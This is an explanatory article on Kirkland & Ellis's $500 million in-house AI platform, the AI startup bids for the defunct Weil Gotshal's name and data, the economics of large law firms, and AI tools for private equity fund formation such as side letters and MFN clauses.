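# Kirkland &amp; Ellis's $500 million AI platform and the bids for Weil Gotshal's name and data

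## How large law firms make money and what they own

Kirkland & Ellis, the American law firm with the highest revenue in the world, announced on 28 May 2026 that it would spend $500 million over three to four years on its own AI platform. On 29 October 2026 Crosby, a two-year-old law firm that does most of its work with AI and has its own lawyers check the results, bid for the name and some internal data of Weil, Gotshal & Manges. The leaders of Weil, a 95-year-old Wall Street firm, had recommended closing it the day before. The Information's *Legal AI Startup Bids for Assets of Fallen Law Firm Weil Gotshal* broke the news of the bid. By mid-November the business press was discussing the two events together, as in PYMNTS's *AI Law Firm Crosby Bids for Weil Gotshal's Name and Data* (2026). Both Kirkland and Crosby are willing to pay to put a law firm's accumulated documents and know-how to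 use, on the theory that an AI system can use them.

Law firms have rarely treated those things as an investment, mostly because of who owns the firms and what the owners do with the profit.

### Partners, associates and the billable hour

A large American law firm is a partnership. Its equity partners are lawyers who own the firm together and share its profits. Some firms also give the title of partner to senior lawyers who are paid a salary instead. Associates are lawyers who rank below the partners, earn a salary and own no share of the firm. The firm mostly bills by the hour, charging the client for each hour a lawyer works (the "billable hour") at a rate that rises with the lawyer's seniority. Semafor describes young lawyers logging their days in six-minute units. Associates bring in more in fees than they cost, and the surplus goes to the equity partners.

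David Lat, who writes a newsletter about the legal profession, reports in *5 Takeaways from Weil Gotshal’s Collapse* (2026) that Weil had revenue of $2.078 billion in 2025, almost 1,200 lawyers, around 1,000 other staff, and an average profit of $5.593 million per equity partner. Twenty-eight American firms had higher revenue.

### Why little money stays in the firm

Most firms pay out their profit every year. Burford Capital, which has a commercial interest in this view because it sells finance to law firms, calls them "cash-in, cash-out businesses" that were never designed to accumulate capital. Law firms cannot sell shares to outside investors, because American professional rules let only lawyers own a law firm. Their remaining sources of capital are partners' contributions, profit the partners agree to leave in the firm, and bank loans.

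Crosby's founders made the same complaint more sharply when they raised $60 million for their own firm. They said America's hundred largest law firms had made $69 billion of profit in a year and paid all of it to their partners. Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby on Big Law R&D, Legora 100, TR + HotShot, Legal Innovators* reported the remark and partly disputed it, replying that firms do invest. They train junior lawyers, index and keep their best work, and constantly solve new legal problems, with the client paying for the research. These examples are a reasonable answer to the charge that firms learn nothing, but they do little to rebut the charge that firms have no money set aside for a project that takes four years to pay off.

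"Every cent" is also an overstatement, because partners put some money back into their firms. Law360 (2024) cited a survey in which more firm leaders were asking partners for larger capital contributions, partly because of new technology. In LawFuel's *Big Law’s Capital Squeeze Sees Partners Pay Up, Firms Power On*, the consultant Joe Altonji also listed AI among the reasons to build up capital.

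A made-up example shows why partners might resist spending on software. Suppose a firm makes $500 million of profit and its 100 equity partners share it equally, so each takes $5 million. If the firm spends $50 million on software, each partner takes $4.5 million that year. A partner with twenty years to go may well earn the money back, but one who plans to retire in two years or has an offer from a rival firm probably won't. A shareholder who leaves a listed company early can sell at a price that reflects the future benefit, while a departing law partner generally gets back only the capital he or she paid in.

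Kirkland's partners face this trade-off now. The firm will pay for its platform out of revenue, according to the Financial Times' *Kirkland & Ellis to spend $500mn building its own AI technology*, and this will reduce the profit available to equity partners, at least in the short term. Such spending has little precedent. Tom Martin, a law teacher and software founder, writes that the legal industry has had no research and development budget for most of its history. In *The AI Law Professor*, Martin (2026) reports that software and internet companies spend an average of about 13% of revenue on research and development, and that American drug companies usually spend more than 20%.

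### Why partners can leave and take clients with them

Long-term investments are difficult for large law firms partly because of money and partly because the owners can leave at short notice and take much of the business with them.

John Morley, a law professor at Yale, explains in The Practice's *Why Law Firms Collapse* (2017) that Rule 5.6(a) of the American Model Rules of Professional Conduct in essence bars a firm from asking its partners to promise to stay. The rule also prohibits noncompete agreements and prevents the firm from keeping a departing partner's capital. The usual justification is that clients should be free to choose their lawyer, and a firm shouldn't be able to sign that freedom away. Morley notes in the full paper, also titled *Why Law Firms Collapse*, that the rule does not apply to lawyers in the United Kingdom or Australia, or to American accounting firms, which their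 partners also own.

In practice, a departing partner notifies clients of the move and reminds them that they may hire whichever lawyer they like. Many clients follow, as do the other partners and the associates who worked on their business. In September 2026, Michael Aiello, Weil's highest-paid partner and the head of its 600-lawyer corporate practice, left for the rival firm Cravath with five other deal partners.

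Departing partners also take their capital with them, and the sums can be large. Howrey, a firm that failed in 2011, paid more than $113 million to departed partners in its last full year, when its total revenue was $262 million. Because the remaining partners share whatever profit is left, each departure gives them another reason to leave.

A law firm is less vulnerable to partners leaving when its clients are loyal to the firm itself, because partners then have less to gain by leaving and do less damage when they do. A firm whose clients are loyal to a few star partners is closer to a federation of small businesses. Legal Evolution (2022) calls the normal model of a large firm a "confederation" and argues that it works so well for some individual lawyers that nobody feels much urgency about firm-wide strategy.

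### What stays when the lawyers go

The clients, the talent and some of the cash can all leave a large law firm, and Larry Ribstein, a scholar of business law, thought the firm itself owned almost nothing. In *The Death of Big Law* (2010), he argued that large firms own no "durable, firm-specific property" and are held together by a shared reputation, which the firm in effect rents out to its lawyers.

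The bids for Weil suggest a longer list. The bidders want what could not walk out of the door, as LawFuel's *AI Law Firms Circle What Is Left of Weil Gotshal* (2026) puts it, and that comes to roughly five kinds of thing:

- Precedents, which here means a firm's model documents and past contracts, the ones its lawyers use as starting points for new ones. (In ordinary legal speech a precedent is a court decision. That is not the sense here.)
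- Playbooks, which are written instructions on which contract terms to accept, refuse or offer instead. A playbook for software contracts might tell a lawyer to ask for unlimited liability if the supplier leaks data, to settle for a cap of three times the annual fee, and to call a partner if the other side offers less.
- Records of negotiated terms. Kirkland has a database called CTRAN, which collects the terms of past mergers and acquisitions so that its lawyers can see what parties have been agreeing to. Weil's equivalent may include contract drafts from each stage of a negotiation, which would show what each side asked for first and where it gave way. Those drafts, and merger templates, are among the data that Crosby is after according to 董, in *百年律所Weil Gotshal轰然倒塌，AI初创公司Crosby递交收购意向书*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting.
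- Software. Weil had a platform called DealVision 360, as well as litigation tools that its own lawyers had built. The tools stayed behind when the lawyers left, a point that LawFuel's *Weil Built the AI But Its Partners Didn’t Stay to Use It* (2026) takes for its headline.
- The name, along with the trademark and whatever trust clients still attach to it.

A law firm's servers hold an enormous amount of material that clients handed over or that lawyers produced for them, but the firm is not free to use or sell it as it likes. Lawyers owe a duty of client confidentiality, which bars them from revealing or misusing information relating to a client's representation. The duty continues after the work ends and after the firm closes. Client files also overlap with the firm's know-how. A past contract is a useful precedent because a client once paid for it, and it may still contain that client's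 prices, plans and worries. Mathias Strasser, whose company Scissero has also expressed interest in Weil's assets, accepts that know-how, aggregated market data and confidential client documents each need a separate assessment.

No firm can store its lawyers' judgement on a server, and lawyers take it with them when they move to another firm. A playbook records that the firm usually refuses a certain clause, but it is much less likely to record why a partner once accepted that clause or how she could tell that the other side was bluffing.

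Ribstein thought this was why law firms do so little research, and his best example is the "pari passu" (equal treatment) clause in Peru's bonds. In 2000 a hedge fund, Elliott Associates, persuaded a Brussels court that the clause barred Peru from paying its other bondholders unless it also paid the fund in proportion. Although this reading was startling and had serious consequences for many bondholders, Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott found that lawyers left the clause alone. One lawyer told them that competitors could easily copy any new wording. On Ribstein's account, no single client had reason to pay for research that would benefit every issuer of bonds, and no firm could own the result, because a contract goes to the other side's lawyers as soon as anyone uses it. The people who did study the problem closely, such as Lee Buchheit of Cleary Gottlieb, could expect a return because the work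 built personal reputations that they could take to another firm.

Ribstein's 2010 prediction that the large-firm model would break down has held up poorly. In 2024, a bank's survey of 130 American firms found that net income had risen 22% in a year. His point about property has held up better, though he allowed one exception. Information can remain a firm's own if the firm uses it only to advise clients and never has to disclose it. CTRAN fits that description because opposing lawyers see the clause Kirkland proposes but not the record of past deals that the firm used to decide how hard to push. An AI system that draws on such records would have the same advantage if the records improve its work.

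### Three ways to get AI

The simplest way for a firm to get AI is to buy a finished product. Two companies, Harvey and Legora, lead the market for legal AI, and the Financial Times found law firms announcing deals with one or the other every week. Buying is quick and the supplier pays for development, but every competitor can buy the same product.

A firm can instead develop a product with a vendor. Freshfields, a London firm, agreed in April 2026 to help Anthropic build specialist legal tools in return for early access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic may later sell those tools to Freshfields' rivals. Weil had an arrangement between this and a plain purchase. On 25 August 2026, nine weeks before Weil's leaders recommended closing the firm, Google Cloud (2026) announced that Weil would be among the first firms to use its Gemini Enterprise for Legal product and would help shape it.

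The third way is for the firm to build its own platform. In *Kirkland & Ellis has form for building its own technology*, Tom Saunders of the research company RSGI lists some firms that did so before Kirkland. Simmons & Simmons launched its platform, Percy, in late 2023, and Saunders reports that 87% of the firm's fee-earning lawyers were using it within a year. Allen & Gledhill, in Singapore, runs its platform entirely on its own premises to meet the confidentiality requirements of clients in financial services.

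A law firm's "own" platform can include software written by other companies. Kirkland is developing its platform with the data company Palantir, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Details on Kirkland’s $500 Million AI Project* (2026). The platform is Kirkland's because, by contract, the firm owns the technology or has the right to own it, and the outside companies may not sell it to anyone else.

The second is that a law firm building a platform usually starts from a general model that somebody else trained, rather than training its own. A general model is a large AI language model that its maker sells for all purposes, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Training one takes vast quantities of text and computing power, and few organisations outside the big technology companies attempt it. The firm adds connections to its own documents, instructions, a sequence of steps for each kind of transaction,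 the screens its lawyers work in, and controls on who may see what. Crosby also works this way, with software that runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The firm's own material can enter such a system in two main ways. With retrieval, the software searches the firm's documents for passages relevant to a lawyer's question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model uses the passages to produce an answer but is not itself changed. If the firm deletes a document from the collection, the system can no longer draw on it. With fine-tuning, the firm or a supplier trains an existing model further on chosen examples, such as several thousand first drafts paired with the versions the parties signed. This changes the model itself, and removing one client's contract afterwards is much harder.

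Martin advises smaller firms that they can get an edge from their closed matters, clause libraries and playbooks without training a model. They can organise the material into a searchable collection and connect it to a retrieval system. 董 suggests that Weil's merger templates and drafts could be used for fine-tuning, though Crosby has not said what it would do with them.

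## Kirkland's $500 million commitment

Kirkland's chairman, Jon Ballis, explained the plan in an interview with the Financial Times, and the firm confirmed it to other news organisations on 28 May 2026. The $500 million covers three to four years, including the first year's spending, which Scarcella (2026) put at $100 million in *Law firm Kirkland to spend $500 million developing its own AI platform*. Legal Cheek's *Kirkland & Ellis sets aside $500 million to build its own AI tools* gives the 2026 figure as "more than" $100 million, with hundreds of millions to follow. The money comes from the firm's revenue, as Martinson (2026) confirmed for Law360 in *Kirkland Investing $500M To Build Its Own AI Platform*.

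Ballis wants to use what he calls the firm's "collective intelligence" throughout the firm, through a single platform. A lawyer helping a client buy a company might now use one program to search the target's contracts for problems, another to find a model agreement and a third to compare drafts. Kirkland wants lawyers to use the platform for the whole assignment, from the first scoping to the signing.

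Beyond that, Kirkland has disclosed little about what the money buys. Saunders remarked on the day of the announcement that the firm had given few details, and the firm declined to tell Reuters whether the platform would rely on a particular AI model. The $500 million may or may not include the cost of the lawyers' own time. Kirkland & Ellis' *AI & Innovation*, the firm's web page about the programme, mentions thousands of hours of work by engineers, data scientists and senior lawyers. A partner cannot bill a client for an hour she spends explaining to an engineer how she negotiates. If Kirkland's lawyers gave up 10,000 hours they could have billed at $1,500 each (both numbers are invented), the firm would have lost $15 million in fees.

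The $500 million also comes on top of what Kirkland already pays for other companies' AI tools, some of which it will continue to license. It is unclear which ones. The Legal AI Index's *Kirkland & Ellis*, an anonymous profile of the firm's AI projects, found no public confirmation that Harvey or Legora is among them. Kirkland's total AI spending is therefore more than $500 million, by an unknown amount.

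Kirkland has barred the outside companies that help build the platform from reselling it. City AM's *Elite law firm to splash £370m on building own AI tool* instead reported that Kirkland itself would not sell the platform to other firms, but most of the coverage supports only the bar on the builders. Saunders points out that a firm that owns its technology outright can decide later whether to commercialise it. In June a Kirkland spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny plans for a product that clients could use directly.

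### What it costs the partners

Kirkland had revenue of about $10.6 billion in 2025. Nicholl (2026), on the careers site LawCareers.Net, reports net income of $6.62 billion and 595 equity partners, and Global Legal Post's *Kirkland’s revenue jumps 20% to top $10bn* gives the same partner count. The $500 million plan therefore costs an average of about $840,000 per equity partner.

| | Cost per year | Share of 2025 revenue | Share of 2025 net income | Per equity partner |
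|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 alone | $100 million | 0.9% | 1.5% | $168,000 |
| $500 million spread evenly over four years | $125 million | 1.2% | 1.9% | $210,000 |
| $500 million spread evenly over three years | $167 million | 1.6% | 2.5% | $280,000 |

The $500 million commitment comes to about $840,000 per equity partner over the whole period. Spending would not be even, because a first year at $100 million leaves $400 million for the next two or three years, or $133 million to $200 million a year. At $200 million a year, the average equity partner would give up about $336,000 annually.

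These sums are small compared with what Kirkland's equity partners earn. Their average profit rose 20% in 2025, or roughly $1.85 million each, to $11.1 million. Even in a year when the plan cost each of them $336,000, it would offset less than a fifth of that increase. Kirkland also paid its 1,228 salaried partners $960 million in 2025, and the AI plan will cost between about a tenth and a fifth of that each year.

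The drop in profit may be even smaller, because Kirkland was spending on AI before it announced anything. In March 2026 Ballis was already describing "substantial investments" in AI technology and staff, so some of this cost is probably in the 2025 accounts. Some partners will still lose out. One who retires in 2027, for example, will have paid for the early years of the platform and will see little of the return. But that partner will give up only about 2% of income, compared with a tenth in the earlier example.

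A smaller firm could not do this as easily. The same programme would have cost Weil 6% to 8% of its 2025 revenue every year. Goodwin, another large American firm, announced in August 2026 that it would spend about $25 million a year, according to its *Law Firms Seek Bespoke Differences in Legal AI* (2026), a notice of a Financial Times article. That is between a seventh and a fifth of Kirkland's annual figure, and it covers tools Goodwin buys as well as those it develops. Global Legal Post's *Kirkland to invest $500m building own AI platform* suggests that AI could help the richest firms pull further ahead, which is plausible given these figures if the spending produces results.

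### Do law firms invest in research?

Martin, who runs a legal AI company, considers the same 1% of revenue a careful, even conservative bet. He compares it with research and development spending by defence contractors, which he puts at 10% to 15% of revenue, and by consumer electronics makers, which he puts at 8% to 12%. The comparison is a bit unfair to Kirkland, because it sets one project at a law firm against the entire research budgets of industries that sell what their researchers design. Kirkland mostly sells its lawyers' work, and it could run a very good research programme for much less than a drug company needs. Still, spending 1% of revenue does not put the firm at risk.

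About two months before Kirkland's announcement, Crosby's founders had made a harsher charge, saying that the hundred largest American firms had earned $69 billion and paid every cent to their partners. Those firms could still have spent money on research, because profit is what remains after expenses such as engineers' salaries and software licences. A firm could spend $100 million on AI and still pay all its profit to its partners, as Kirkland may well do in 2026.

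The founders added that the $69 billion exceeded Google's research budget. This has the same flaw, since it compares the law firms' profit with a cost that Google deducts before reporting its own profit. A fairer comparison would use each side's research spending as a share of revenue, and law firms would still compare poorly.

The $69 billion figure is about right but probably a year old. Figures published by Xira show that the hundred firms' combined net income passed $69 billion in 2024. TBPN Digest's *Crosby raises $60M Series B and crosses $1B in client contracts* (2026), a machine-written summary of an interview with the Crosby founder Ryan Daniels, gives nearly the same figure for 2025. But net income rose another 16.3% that year according to LawFuel (2026), which would bring it to about $80 billion, so the founders' figure is, if anything, too low.

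In the same interview, Daniels argued for redirecting even a fraction of partner profits into better tools, and Kirkland is now doing so. Artificial Lawyer, in its reply to the founders, had written that large firms were unlikely to divert partner profits into an entirely new, AI-first way of working. It is less clear whether Kirkland will change its way of working that much. Its website promises to rethink completely how legal work is done, but the plan so far is to give better tools to the lawyers it already has.

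Kirkland's annual spending on its AI platform is small relative to the top hundred firms as a group, at about 0.2% of their combined 2025 profit. If all hundred spent the same share of revenue as Kirkland, they would put between $2 billion and $3 billion a year into AI platforms. Goodwin's budget and the projects at other firms suggest that Kirkland won't be alone, but they don't yet point to spending on that scale.

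### Who is building it

A Kirkland spokesperson gave Bloomberg Law the firm's staffing numbers in mid-June. Bloomberg Law's *Kirkland’s $500 Million AI Gambit Requires a Cast of Hundreds* (2026) reports an AI and innovation team of more than 180 AI engineers and data scientists. It also reports about 50 "dedicated" AI engineers currently at work, roughly 35 from partner companies and more than 15 in-house. More than 250 Kirkland lawyers also take part, including about 100 equity partners.

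The 50 AI engineers are probably part of the 180, which would explain why the two counts differ. Scarcella's report for Reuters describes the 180 as technology professionals "inside and outside the firm". The 50 would be the engineers who build AI software full time, and the other 130 or so would be data scientists and people who combine AI work with other duties, some at Kirkland and some at its outside partners. If so, only the 15 or so in-house AI engineers clearly work for Kirkland itself. Kirkland's claim on its website to have the largest AI and innovation team of any law firm may depend on counting outsiders.

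The 250 lawyers come on top of the technologists. They are about 6% of Kirkland's 4,239 lawyers, while the 100 equity partners are about one in six of the firm's owners. (Legal Cheek and City AM wrote of 100 "partners", which at Kirkland could include salaried ones, but Bloomberg Law specifies equity partners.)

Kirkland told Bloomberg Law that these lawyers work in "AI Pods" and "custom builds", terms that Bloomberg Law did not define. In the software industry, a pod is usually a small team of people with different skills who stay with one problem, and a custom build is software made for one customer. Kirkland's website describes engineers, data scientists and senior lawyers working together, which fits that usage. An AI Pod would then be something like two engineers, a data scientist and several lawyers from one practice, and a custom build would be a tool they make. This is a guess from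 ordinary usage, and Kirkland may mean something more specific.

According to Martin, the lawyers have described in detail how they do their jobs so that the builders can fit the platform to the firm's methods. These descriptions could capture some of what a firm's files leave out, such as why a partner once accepted an unusual clause.

Partners have reasons both to share what they know and to hold it back. As owners, they gain if every associate can draw on the best partners' knowledge. But a partner's bargaining power, inside the firm and with rival firms, comes partly from knowing things her colleagues don't, and a good written record of her judgement makes her easier to replace. About 100 equity partners are taking part, which Bloomberg Law takes as a sign that the programme reaches well into the firm's legal ranks. It is a good sign, but the figure doesn't distinguish partners who spend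 a day a week on the project from those who sat for a single interview.

A budget of $125 million to $167 million a year is roughly $690,000 to $930,000 for each of the 180 technologists. Assuming each costs the firm $400,000 a year, the team would cost $72 million a year, leaving $53 million to $95 million for computing, data preparation, outside companies' overheads and new staff. The budget is therefore big enough for the team to grow, and in June Kirkland had nearly 40 open jobs in AI and legal technology in Chicago and Houston.

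One of those jobs was for a director to manage "on-premise" clusters of graphics processing units, the chips that run and train AI models, along with services on Microsoft's cloud. A firm with its own chips can run and fine-tune models on its premises, so client documents don't have to leave the building. Kirkland declined to tell Bloomberg Law whether it had bought any chips. Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Capitalize on Internal Data to Stand Out in AI Age* (2026) calls it unlikely that Kirkland will train a large language model from scratch and says the firm may build on models from the big technology companies, as others have.

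### From CTRAN to the first new tool

Kirkland has built technology on its own records before. Its database of deal terms, CTRAN, dates to 2017, according to Martin. If buyers had begun holding back a smaller share of the price against later claims, a Kirkland lawyer acting for a seller could see that in the database and press for the same.

Saunders says moves like this arguably helped make Kirkland the world's largest law firm by revenue, and Martin makes the same point with less hedging. Neither gives evidence that separates the database's effect from that of other causes, such as the firm's aggressive hiring or the growth of private equity, where Kirkland has many of its clients. CTRAN does show that Kirkland could get busy lawyers to contribute to a shared system and keep it going for years, and the new platform will need the same sort of discipline.

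The AI platform is a harder project than CTRAN. CTRAN holds deal terms, such as percentages and time limits, that a person can check against a signed contract, so a wrong entry is easy to correct. Ballis wants the new system to convey lawyers' judgement, which differs even within one firm.

Work on the platform seems to have started well before May 2026. Bloomberg Law inferred this from the size of the team, and the first tool appeared only a week after the announcement. Kirkland developed the tool with Palantir to handle parts of fund formation, the legal work of setting up an investment fund and agreeing terms with its investors. Erica Berthou, a partner in the investment funds practice, has since demonstrated it at a Palantir conference. On 27 October Latham & Watkins, the second-largest firm by revenue, said it would develop fund formation tools with Harvey, and Lewallen (2026), in *Latham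 teams up with Harvey to develop AI fund formation tools*, compared that plan with Kirkland's project with Palantir. Kirkland's tool serves one practice, far short of a platform for every lawyer in the firm, but the programme was only five months old by then.

In 2025 Kirkland also appointed its first chief executive, Gary Levin, a former managing director of the investment company Blackstone. Ballis said the firm created the post because of its size and its need for more attention to operations, and did not mention AI. Still, a four-year programme that covers every practice is easier to manage with someone responsible for the whole firm.

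### Why Kirkland doesn't just buy

Ballis mainly argues that the available products are "raising the floor for everyone" and that clients don't hire Kirkland for the floor. Harvey serves more than 1,000 law firms and Legora around 700, according to City AM. If a client can get the same software at any of them, the software is no reason to pay for Kirkland. Alma Asay, chief innovation officer at the law firm Crowell & Moring, similarly asks what would set her firm apart if it used only tools that everyone can buy.

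This shows that a bought tool gives a firm no lasting advantage over others that buy it, but a tool the firm builds may not give it one either. Kirkland's platform will do so only if the firm's records and its lawyers' accounts of their work make the output noticeably better than that of a general model or a Harvey subscription, and Ballis has offered no measurements.

Addleshaw Goddard, Clifford Chance and Mishcon de Reya launched their own AI systems in 2023. Addleshaw Goddard, a London firm, says that more than 90% of its staff use its system, AGPT, and that they enter 4,000 to 5,000 requests a day. These figures are evidence that lawyers will adopt a home-built tool, but not that clients get better advice or that the firm wins work because of it.

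Kirkland has more deal experience to draw on than most firms. It advised on deals worth $829 billion in 2025, nearly double the year before, and had an 18% share of the market by deal value. That share overstates how many deals the firm saw, because a few very large ones account for much of the value. But Kirkland still sees how parties negotiate across much of the top of the market, and a competitor with a tenth of the deals can't get the same record by hiring more engineers. This is also a reason for other firms to be careful about imitating it. The American Arbitration Association's podcast episode *Kirkland’s $500 Million AI Bet and the Future of Junior Lawyers* argues that each firm's AI strategy should reflect its own strengths. The American firm Polsinelli has bought Thomson Reuters' legal AI product and ChatGPT and adds its own features around them. Its chief operating officer, Regan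 Lemke, told Bloomberg Government that Polsinelli is a law firm and "not a tech shop".

Building its own AI may also protect a law firm from future competition. A firm that buys an AI product and works with the supplier to improve it shows the supplier how lawyers do their job. Harvey and Legora increasingly pitch their products directly to companies' legal departments, which are law firms' clients. Dom Conte, co-founder of Purple, which builds AI tools for law firms, thinks firms that buy off the shelf are helping to build their future competitor. Conte gains if firms agree with him. Harvey and Legora declined to comment. The risk still seems real to me for routine work, where a legal department with good software may not need outside lawyers, but smaller for the large transactions for which Kirkland is known.

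### If general models catch up

A platform that takes four years to build could become redundant if Anthropic, OpenAI or Google releases a general model that does the same work. Software that makes up for a weakness in today's models is no longer needed once newer models no longer have that weakness. For example, a firm that spent 2024 writing elaborate instructions to stop a model losing track of a long contract may find that the next model can handle the contract without them.

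Kirkland told Bloomberg Law that its platform is "model agnostic", meaning that the firm can replace the underlying model without rebuilding everything else. On its website, the firm says it is investing in its capacity to build systems rather than in any specific technology. So when a better general model comes out, Kirkland's platform should improve too.

But its rivals' tools will improve at the same time, and Kirkland is paying for a lead over them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an expert would find 100 points to raise in a draft contract. This year a general model finds 80 of them and Kirkland's platform finds 90. Two years later the general model finds 95 and the platform 97. Kirkland's tool has improved, but its lead has shrunk from ten points to two. That lead might still be worth $500 million if those two points decide a billion-dollar deal, which is more or less what Ballis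 means by not being hired for the floor. If they are trivial, Kirkland will have spent the money on very little advantage.

The lead will last longer where it depends on facts that no general model can have seen. Even a very capable model can't work out what a particular investor privately agreed to in 2023 unless someone gives it the document, but it can learn drafting from public contracts and general training. The parts of Kirkland's plan that work most like CTRAN are therefore the safest, while general models are most likely to match the parts that try to write down general good practice.

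A firm that fine-tunes a model and later switches to a new one can keep its training examples but has to repeat the training and testing. Crosby has so far relied on general models with carefully organised instructions and documents, but it expects to start fine-tuning its own models within roughly 18 months of March 2026. Daniels compares Crosby's path to that of AI coding companies, which benefited early from general models but later needed to fine-tune as they gathered data and faced more competition. This is slight evidence against the view that general models will make custom work pointless, though Daniels had just raised money partly to do such work.

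A custom platform also has the faults of the model it is built on. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street firm, apologised to a federal judge for AI-generated false citations and other errors in a filing. Kirkland's lawyers will have to check their platform's output for similar errors.

Bloomberg Law asked what return Kirkland expects and what would make it reconsider if AI became a commodity sooner than it anticipates. The firm did not answer or give any benchmarks. Its best protection may be that it pays for the platform from revenue each year, with only a fifth of the total due in 2026. Unless its supplier contracts prevent it, the firm could stop or change course with most of the money unspent.

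### How much Kirkland still depends on vendors

The model-agnostic design lets Kirkland switch language models, so the firm doesn't depend on any one company that makes them. Bloomberg Law concluded that the design also protects Kirkland from being locked in to Palantir, but that is probably too generous. The fund formation tool runs on Palantir's own AI platform, as Mergers & Acquisitions' *Palantir Technologies Launches Fund Formation Platform with Kirkland & Ellis* (2026) describes. If Kirkland left Palantir, it might have to rebuild the links to its documents, the steps of each process and the controls on who can see what, and those take much longer to replace than a model.

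Kirkland's ownership rights help, but they probably don't include the general platform that Palantir sells to its other customers. If they don't, Kirkland could own the tool and still need a licence for the software it runs on.

About 35 of the 50 dedicated engineers, or 70%, come from partner companies. Besides Palantir, Kirkland works with other design and engineering firms, which it declined to name. Using several suppliers is safer than relying on one, but engineers who build a system know things about it that are never documented, and most of these engineers can leave when their contracts end. Simmons & Simmons avoided this problem by building Percy entirely with its own team and running it inside its own network. Kirkland says its in-house group is growing.

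The bar on resale also has a limit. It stops Palantir from selling Kirkland's tool to Latham, but it is much harder to stop engineers who have spent a year with Kirkland's fund lawyers from using what they learned when they design a product for someone else. This is a milder form of Conte's worry about off-the-shelf software, and a firm that builds with outside help can reduce the risk by contract but not remove it. Rivals can also get comparable tools elsewhere. Latham has turned to Harvey, and A&O Shearman plans to sell other firms its own AI tools, including some for fund formation, the practice where Kirkland began.

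## Two AI systems for setting up private equity funds

Fund formation is a sensible place for a large law firm to start with AI. The lawyers write long documents that closely resemble those for the last fund, negotiate them with dozens of investors at once, and then have to keep hundreds of promises consistent for a decade or more. On 4 June 2026, Kirkland launched the tool it built with Palantir, while Latham & Watkins and Harvey are still developing theirs. Kirkland wants a tool that no other firm can have, whereas Latham is helping Harvey build a product that other firms may later be able to buy.

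### How lawyers set up a fund

A private equity fund is a pool of money that a manager uses to buy companies, hoping to sell them at a profit some years later. Much of the money comes from institutions such as pension funds and sovereign wealth funds. Each investor makes a commitment, which is a promise to pay up to a certain amount over time, when the manager asks for it.

Stanford Law School's *SwiftLaw* (2026) lists three core documents that the manager's lawyers draft first. The limited partnership agreement is the main contract between the manager and all the investors. It sets terms such as the manager's fee, the split of profits and the kinds of company the fund may buy. The private placement memorandum, written for possible investors, describes the fund and its risks. The subscription document is the form an investor signs to join the fund and state its commitment.

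Each investor's lawyers then read the drafts and send back comments. One investor may want a lower fee, and another may want a limit on how much the fund can put into a single company. The manager's lawyers can refuse the request, change the main contract for everyone, or grant the request in a side letter, a separate agreement that applies only to that investor.

Side letters settle a lot of arguments quickly, but they make investors worry that somebody else got a better deal. Many investors therefore insist on a "most favoured nation" (MFN) clause, named after a similar promise in trade treaties. It lets an investor claim terms that the manager gave to others. Managers usually limit it by size, so that an investor with a small commitment can't claim a discount meant for a large one. Once the last investors have signed, the lawyers collect the terms of all the side letters, show each investor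 the ones it may claim, and record what it chooses.

The manager then has to keep these promises for as long as the fund lasts. Some are due on fixed dates, such as quarterly reports. Others apply only if something happens, such as a promise to tell an investor about any lawsuit against the manager. Those are easier to forget because nobody has a reason to think about them until then.

The start-up SmartEsq says lawyers typically spend 2,000 hours or more forming a fund, according to LawNext's *SmartEsq Launches AI Platform to Transform Private Fund Legal Operations* (2025). SmartEsq sells software meant to cut those hours, so it has a reason to choose a high figure. At a hypothetical rate of $1,500 an hour, 2,000 hours would cost $3 million.

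### An example with three investors

Suppose a fund has three investors, each with one special term in its side letter. Each may also claim any term that the manager gave to an investor of its own size or smaller. (The fund and all its numbers are invented.)

| Investor | Commitment | Term in its own side letter | Terms it may also claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension fund | $200 million | Annual fee of 1.5% instead of 2% | The insurer's and the foundation's |
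| Insurer | $100 million | Accounts within 45 days of the end of each quarter | The foundation's |
| Foundation | $50 million | Right to stay out of any gambling company the fund buys | None |

The insurer, in the middle, can claim the foundation's right to stay out of gambling but not the pension fund's discount, which would save it $500,000 a year.

A term that causes the manager little trouble when one investor has it can cause much more when others claim it. Say the fund wants to buy a casino for $35 million. Normally each investor would pay a tenth of its commitment, so the pension fund would pay $20 million, the insurer $10 million and the foundation $5 million. If the foundation uses its right to stay out and the other two have to cover the gap, they pay about $23.3 million and $11.7 million. If the insurer has claimed the same right and uses it, the pension fund has to pay the whole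 $35 million. If the pension fund has also claimed the right and uses it, nobody is left to pay. So before the manager's lawyers give a term to the smallest investor, they need to know who else could claim it.

If all investors are of different sizes, three investors create three cases in which one can claim a term from another's letter, and 60 investors create 1,770. If each letter contains ten terms, the 60 investors create 17,700 combinations of an investor and a term it might claim.

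Lawyers don't go through these one at a time. They copy the terms into a single document, sort them by size of investor, and send each investor the part that applies to it. Even so, a lot of the work takes judgement:

- Two letters may promise the same thing in different words, and the lawyers have to decide whether they really match.
- Most MFN clauses have exceptions. An investor usually can't claim a term that another got because of its legal status, such as a state pension fund's duty to publish certain information.
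- Some terms come with a condition. If the pension fund got its discount for signing early, an investor that signed late may not qualify even if it is just as large.
- Commitments change until the fund closes to new investors. If the foundation raises its commitment to $100 million, it and the insurer can claim each other's terms. If a new investor joins with $75 million and twelve special terms, the insurer and the pension fund can both claim from that list.

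Ropes & Gray, an American law firm, says its clients' side letters often involve hundreds of investor-specific provisions. Mandee Gruen, who co-chairs the investment funds practice at Goodwin, called work on side letters "often a lengthy and unrewarding task" in a comment that LegalTechTalk published. She was promoting software that speeds up this work, but most lawyers would agree with her.

### Continuation vehicles

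A manager who wants to keep a company past a fund's planned end can set up a new fund, called a continuation vehicle, to buy the company from the old fund. City AM's *Kirkland & Ellis partners with Palantir for AI-driven private equity work* describes this as a private equity firm effectively selling companies to itself. Investors in the old fund can take cash or move their stake into the new one.

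These deals have become a business of their own. The investment firm HarbourVest raised $1.1 billion for a fund that focuses on continuation deals for single companies, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advised HarbourVest Partners* (2026). The whole market for second-hand stakes in private funds, which includes continuation deals, grew from $40 billion in 2015 to $132 billion in 2021, according to a slide presentation by Kirkland & Ellis (2022).

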